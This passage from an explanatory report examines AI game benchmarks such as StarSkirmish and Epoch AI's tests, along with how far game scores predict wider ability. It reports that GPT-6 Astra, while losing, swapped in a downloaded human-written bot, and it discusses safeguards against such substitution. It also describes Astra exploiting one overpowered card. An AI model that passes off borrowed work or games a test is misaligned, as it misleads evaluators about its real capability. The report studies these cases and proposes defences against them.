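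But the conditions also favour the models in some ways. All three maps have only two starting positions, so a bot always knows where its enemy's base is. It also meets only Protoss opponents. In a tournament like AIIDE's, it would have to scout larger maps for the enemy and handle all three races. The human-written bots were built for these tournament conditions, which McPheeters describes as significantly harder than the ones that produced the 7%.

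### Choosing opponents that win

The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots (tiers B, A and S) was the best predictor of its score. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini started playing these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Muse Wonder Full, Haiku and Luna rarely or never played them.

Such practice might help because once a bot beats the demonstration bots every time, further wins against them don't show what to improve. A loss to Stardust can show, for example, that the bot expanded too late or attacked when it should have retreated. The same seven bots also account for more than half of the test games, so a model that practises against them is preparing for most of its test games.

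Practising against stronger bots may not have caused the higher scores. The correlation is based on nine models, and a better programmer may both write better code and choose better opponents. Fable scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots, so a model can reach the upper half without hard practice. McPheeters could test the effect of practice by telling Haiku and Luna to play the strong bots from the start and comparing the results with their usual runs. If their scores hardly changed, that would suggest that more skilled models tend to choose stronger opponents, and that the extra practice does little to raise their scores.

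### GPT-6 Astra and the borrowed bot

On 2 October 2026, between the two versions, StarSkirmish ran a three-way contest in front of viewers between Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kotzer (2026) reports in *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* that Astra, which was doing badly, downloaded the human-written bot Stardust and replaced its own bot with it. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, describes this as an attempt and adds that "the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one".

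McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, let Astra continue but undid the change so that its code would stay uncontaminated, according to a post on X that Kicevski reproduces. Astra therefore competed with an earlier version of its own bot.

Kotzer reports that a few hours later McPheeters said Astra could now beat top-tier bots. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that two days after the match McPheeters asked whether Astra could "avoid going 0 — 1000" and answered that it could not. The quoted posts don't name the opponent, so both statements could be true if they refer to different bots. The 7% in version 0.2 is the better guide to Astra's strength against the best human-written bots, because it comes from a fixed number of games under published rules.

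Headlines described Astra as frustrated, a word also used in a widely shared post by the esports commentator Rod Breslau. The record shows only that Astra kept losing and then replaced its bot. Whether this was cheating depends on the instructions. If Astra was told to produce the strongest possible bot and wasn't forbidden to download one, importing Stardust was an effective way to follow the instructions literally. It would still have ruined the result, because the contest is meant to measure what a model can write itself.

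### What the rules and checks have to cover

An undetected substitution could change the ranking. If four of a model's bots score 40 and the fifth is a copy of a leading bot that scores 90, the model's average rises to 50, well above the three models that tied at 37 to 39. Viewers noticed the October substitution, but version 0.2 needed 45 separate one-hour runs, too many to rely on someone happening to watch.

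The instructions should state which code a model may use. StarSkirmish supplies libraries and three complete demonstration bots, so "write your own bot" is ambiguous. A clearer rule would allow the supplied files and forbid code or compiled programs from any other bot.

What a model can access matters as much as its instructions. In version 0.2, McPheeters turned off the coding tools' web search and gave the agents no other internet connection. The description of version 0.1 includes no such restriction. Even without internet access, a model with a command line might find and copy the practice opponents' files if they are on the same machine. The safest arrangement is to run the opponents on a separate machine and let the model request games and read the results.

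A model may also reproduce code from its training data, which could include Stardust's public source. Blocking network access does not prevent this, but organisers can compare each finished bot's code and play with those of well-known public bots. Many bots legitimately share libraries and standard openings, so a person should examine close matches before anyone disqualifies a run. Recompiling every bot from source on a clean machine would also expose any bot that depends on a hidden copy of another program.

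The bot's behaviour in the game needs checking too. BWAPI has an option that reveals the whole map, which organisers have to disable so that no bot gains an advantage from it.

The rules should also cover what happens after a violation. McPheeters restored Astra's code, but a model that has read Stardust's source may still have it in its context and write parts of it again. For a scored run, it would be cleaner to stop, record the violation and start again with no memory of the first attempt. The published results should include the number of violations, because a model that reaches 45 without any is different from one that reaches 45 after organisers have discarded two of its runs.

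## What a result in a game shows about wider ability

A StarSkirmish score, even from a run with no violations, measures how well a model writes Protoss bots in an hour. People usually conclude more than that from a good result in a game. They may think that the system understands the game, that its skill will carry over to other work, or that it is more capable in general.

### From winning to understanding

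Game-playing agents often can't play a game after a rule changes, though a person who understands the game usually can. The news site VentureBeat writes that an agent with expert skill in StarCraft II couldn't play a similar game at any level, and that slight changes to StarCraft II itself would make it play worse. The kill rate of Pearce and Zhu's Counter-Strike agent fell by about nine-tenths on maps it had never seen. Some SMAC teams won while observing little more than how much time had passed.

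OpenAI Five's developers could carry the trained network over to each new version of Dota 2 because, as Berner and colleagues explain, most of what it had learned still applied. But the network needed further training every time.

The best evidence for robustness is the public Arena, where only 29 of 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five. Most of those 29 teams won only once, so VentureBeat's report that ordinary players found ways to beat it "reliably" within days is too strong. The Arena shows that the agent could handle thousands of unfamiliar opponents, but the rules stayed the same throughout, so it didn't test whether the agent could handle unfamiliar rules. Developers could test this by changing the price of an item or the strength of a tower, giving the agent no further training, and comparing its loss of skill with that of experienced players facing the same change.

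A sequel offers a similar test for language models, which may have read a great deal about the older game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards, and on its 2026 sequel. At each game's hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra also did better relative to the best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. It won about a fifth as often as they did in the original and over a third as often in the sequel, which suggests that its skill didn't come only from remembered advice.

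A high score can also come from a single trick. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. GPT-6 Astra completed all of them in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Epoch AI banned the card because it let the model avoid much of the planning around fatigue and travel that the benchmark was meant to test.

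Finding the trick took some understanding. The best human tester had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering what it could do. But a perfect score obtained this way is weak evidence of skill at managing fatigue. Epoch AI retested several other leading models without the card, and their scores changed little, so the ban probably didn't distort comparisons with older results.

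### From the game to other work

OpenAI Five's network takes in data about heroes and towers and produces orders for a hero. It has no output for moving a finger, so, as Quartz points out, it couldn't control a robot hand. Togelius told Quartz that he hadn't seen many systems trained on a game and then transferred to the real world, but that "the methods invented for playing a game transferred". In one possible exception, reported by VentureBeat, researchers at the University of Eastern Finland and Aalto University say they transferred skills learned in Doom to a real robot.

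The best-known case of methods transferred from a game is OpenAI's robot hand, which was meant to hold a block and turn it to a chosen orientation. The robotics project began at about the same time as the Dota project, and its team had spent months building its own training system. When the Dota bot began beating professionals in 2017, the robotics team tried the Dota system. Jonas Schneider, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Quartz that it matched their earlier results "within just a couple weeks".

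The robotics team reused the learning algorithm and Rapid, the software that runs copies of a simulation on thousands of processors and combines what is learned in each. The hand still had to learn its task from scratch in its own simulation. That took two days, while the Dota agent of the time trained for two weeks and used more than 20 times as much computing power.

This is good evidence that a training system built for a game can save months of engineering elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the game was necessary, because Schneider compared the Dota system only with his team's own earlier attempt. A general training system built for another purpose might have worked as well.

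Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I.— Why Video Games Are Key to Better A.I*, reports that Greg Brockman presented the victory over OG as a sign of AI's promise for tasks such as controlling a robot hand. The hand was already working in August 2018, when OpenAI Five was still losing to professional teams, and it would have worked just as well if OG had won. We therefore also can't learn anything about the victory from the hand.

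Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any continuous contest between two teams, as long as developers can run hundreds of thousands of simulated copies at once. The methods also worked for the robot hand, which has no opposing team, so the simulation seems to be the more important condition. It is also the harder one to meet outside games. Developers can simulate a hand turning a block fairly well, but they can't yet do the same for a customer deciding whether to sign a contract.

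AlphaStar's methods have mostly stayed within games. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat in 2018 that games were a "convenient proving ground" for algorithms that would later work on real problems. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star adopted AlphaStar's league, and AlphaStar Unplugged built on its use of human recordings, but all three are StarCraft II projects. Berner and colleagues thought another AlphaStar method, letting the value function see the opponent's observations during training, was worth trying in Dota 2. These examples show that the methods were useful to other game researchers, but they aren't evidence of practical use outside games.

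Monte Carlo tree search, an older method, has found a use further from games. Researchers developed it to play Go, and the European Space Agency later used it to plan the paths of space probes, Togelius told Quartz. VentureBeat lists many fields that use reinforcement learning, including chip design and video compression. The list shows that reinforcement learning is useful, but not that these fields needed research on games to adopt it.

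A language model that plays a game can also write a report or analyse data, so nobody has to move a trained agent from one task to another. The question of transfer becomes whether a good score in the game predicts good work on other tasks.

Epoch AI's tests suggest that a model that plays a game well doesn't always do other work well. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of Slay the Spire runs at the basic difficulty. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Astra tied for the lead, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding, and worst on open-ended ones, such as designing an informative experiment. A game is a well-defined task, since its rules determine what counts as success.

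### From one score to general capability

A more systematic check is to rank the same models on a game and on other benchmarks and see how well the rankings agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If no models are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

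McPheeters reports a correlation of 0.26 between scores on StarSkirmish version 0.2 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general tests. GPT-6 Astra ranks first of the nine models in StarSkirmish but ties for fourth among them on the index. StarSkirmish results are closer to those of Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems solved in C++, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, though only seven of the nine models have WeirdML scores.

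A rank correlation based on nine models is very unstable, because moving one model can change it a lot. If two rankings agree perfectly except that the top model in one comes last in the other, the other eight models each move up a place. The misplaced model then has a rank difference of 8 and the others each have a difference of 1, so Σd² is 64 + 8 = 72 and ρ falls from 1 to 1 − 432/720 = 0.40.

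An approximate 95% range for the true correlation comes from

tanh(artanh ρ ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

For a ρ of 0.26 and nine models, the range is −0.49 to 0.79, so the relationship between StarSkirmish and the index could be strongly positive, absent or negative. If the correlation stayed at 0.26, it would take about 58 models to rule out zero. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how well benchmarks agree, used 57 model configurations with scores on nine benchmarks.

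The stronger correlations need the same caution. With seven models, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.8 would have a range of 0.12 to 0.97, which overlaps widely with the range for the index. The seven models with WeirdML scores all come from Anthropic or OpenAI and include each company's cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Some of the agreement may just reflect that small models tend to do worse at everything.

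In September, McPheeters reported that version 0.1 of StarSkirmish correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks, and presented this as evidence that it measures long-term reasoning and coding ability. By version 0.2, the correlation with one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, had largely disappeared. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full rank near the top of Terminal-Bench but near the bottom of StarSkirmish.

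McPheeters suggests that developers now tune their models for the best-known benchmarks, while less prominent tests of difficult coding still give similar results. This is plausible, but the models, harness, reasoning effort and scoring also changed between the versions. With so few models, the shift could also be chance. StarSkirmish and Vals IOI both require C++, which might explain their similar results even if developers didn't tune for the better-known benchmarks.

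*RehearsalBench* (2026) shows how to report such a comparison more carefully. It tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Across 12 models, the ranking on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking on real changes. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times, and a correlation that high almost never appeared (p = 0.0002). When they left out two of the real changes, both at US banks, the correlation fell to 0.73. A dozen models can therefore establish that a strong relationship exists, but not exactly how strong it is.

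The same researchers checked whether price, a simpler measure, would predict the results. Ranking models by price put 67% of pairs in the right order, fewer than their benchmark did. McPheeters could make the same comparison for StarSkirmish. If price predicted olympiad programming scores as well as StarSkirmish does, the game would add little information about general coding ability.

For now, a StarSkirmish score is best treated as one measurement among many. The Epoch Capabilities Index likewise combines 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles and Earthborne Rangers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Readers can then see whether a model plays a game better or worse than its other results would predict.

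### Why the laboratories left games and why games came back

By 2019 the largest laboratories had reached their goals in StarCraft II and Dota 2. In 2018 Schneider had told Quartz that he hoped Dota would be "kind of the last video game milestone". Vanian reports that after the match against OG, Brockman said OpenAI would study how to train systems on less data and would need to raise billions of dollars. A spokesperson later told VentureBeat that OpenAI no longer used games as benchmarks "as much" because it was shifting to other areas, including language.

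Researchers also had few obvious games left to target. Mike Cook, the researcher who had questioned OpenAI Five's reactions, told VentureBeat that a good target must have a clear standard to beat, be familiar to people who don't play games, and feel meaningful to beat. Chess and Go met all three conditions. A shooter such as Call of Duty meets the first two, but people expect computers to have fast reactions, so a win would impress them less.

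LLM Skirmish, published in February 2026, praises a year of renewed interest in using games to test language models. Interest has returned partly because leading models now get nearly everything right on many fixed tests. *Balance of Benchmarks* describes pairs of models that each answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by a single answer. A game between two models gets harder as the opponents improve.

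Researchers also use games to study whether models can learn from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) argues that working out an unfamiliar game resembles learning a new job. In its July results, models played Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and took notes, but their scores stayed roughly flat. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

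Epoch AI then measured learning directly by comparing a model's scores with and without eight practice games. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The July finding was therefore out of date within months, so failure in a game can be temporary, just as a win doesn't establish wider ability.

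### The case against games and the case for them

Critics object most strongly to the unlimited practice that programs get. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, told VentureBeat that people wrongly assume that "things that are hard for humans are hard for computers". A program can play a game millions of times and get a score each time, which most real work doesn't allow. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that a large enough network with enough training examples will beat any game, so researchers learn nothing new from another win. He thought laboratories chose famous games for publicity.

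8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a recent example, a program of the same name that learned Slay the Spire from scratch by playing 13.8 million games in about a month on one desktop computer. The program won 90 of 100 runs at a very high difficulty with one of the game's characters, but its skill is confined to Slay the Spire. That win rate is roughly equal to the best people's and far above the best language model's 20% at the hardest setting, though the test conditions may differ.

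Critics also object that game-playing systems are expensive to train and that games are too far removed from real tasks. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind spent $35 million training one version of AlphaGo. Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI called games too abstract and simple to be good benchmarks, although he valued them for training. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, wanted to judge systems by the range of tasks they can perform.

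Defenders reply that games are useful because their rules are clear. Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, which sells gaming hardware, called games "clearly defined sandboxes" with objectives that the real world lacks. The score doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and an opponent, unlike an exam question, can adapt to a player's weaknesses. Each match also develops differently, so a model can't memorise an answer sheet, though it can still memorise strategies. Epoch AI tested the Slay the Spire sequel for that reason.

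Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, told VentureBeat that a game is a good benchmark if it requires skills that are harder for machines than for people, such as communicating or adapting quickly. He gave Counter-Strike as an example of a poor benchmark, since bots have long beaten people at it through fast reflexes and accurate aim. That is true of bots that read enemy positions from the game, but agents that play from the screen still lose to good players, so an agent's inputs matter as much as the choice of game.

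The objection about unlimited practice was strong against OpenAI Five and is weaker against a language model that has never trained on the game. It becomes strong again if developers train their models on the benchmark, as they can with StarSkirmish. The cost has also moved from training to testing. Every game a language model plays costs money, so researchers may run too few games to tell the models apart.

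### Reading a headline result

Readers can judge a headline about AI winning a game by the answers to five questions. If the announcement leaves one unanswered, the less impressive answer is the safer assumption until they can check.

1. **Which version?** Find the version of the game and of the benchmark. StarSkirmish scores from September and October 2026 use different scales, and GPT-6 Astra's published Earthborne Rangers score comes from games without the overpowered card.
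2. **Which restrictions?** Look for missing characters, items, maps or phases of play, and for decisions left to scripts. "Beat the world champions at Dota 2" means with 17 of 117 heroes.
3. **Which inputs?** Check whether the system saw the screen or received data, how fast it could act, and whether the game paused while it was thinking.
4. **How many games?** Work out the range of win rates that fits the record. Two wins out of two are compatible with a system that usually loses. For a language model, also check whether the games came from several independent runs.
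5. **Against whom?** A perfect record can come from weak opposition. GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort won all 18 of its games in Brood War Bench, but only against other language-model agents, and Swerdlow judged that no competitor played above beginner level.
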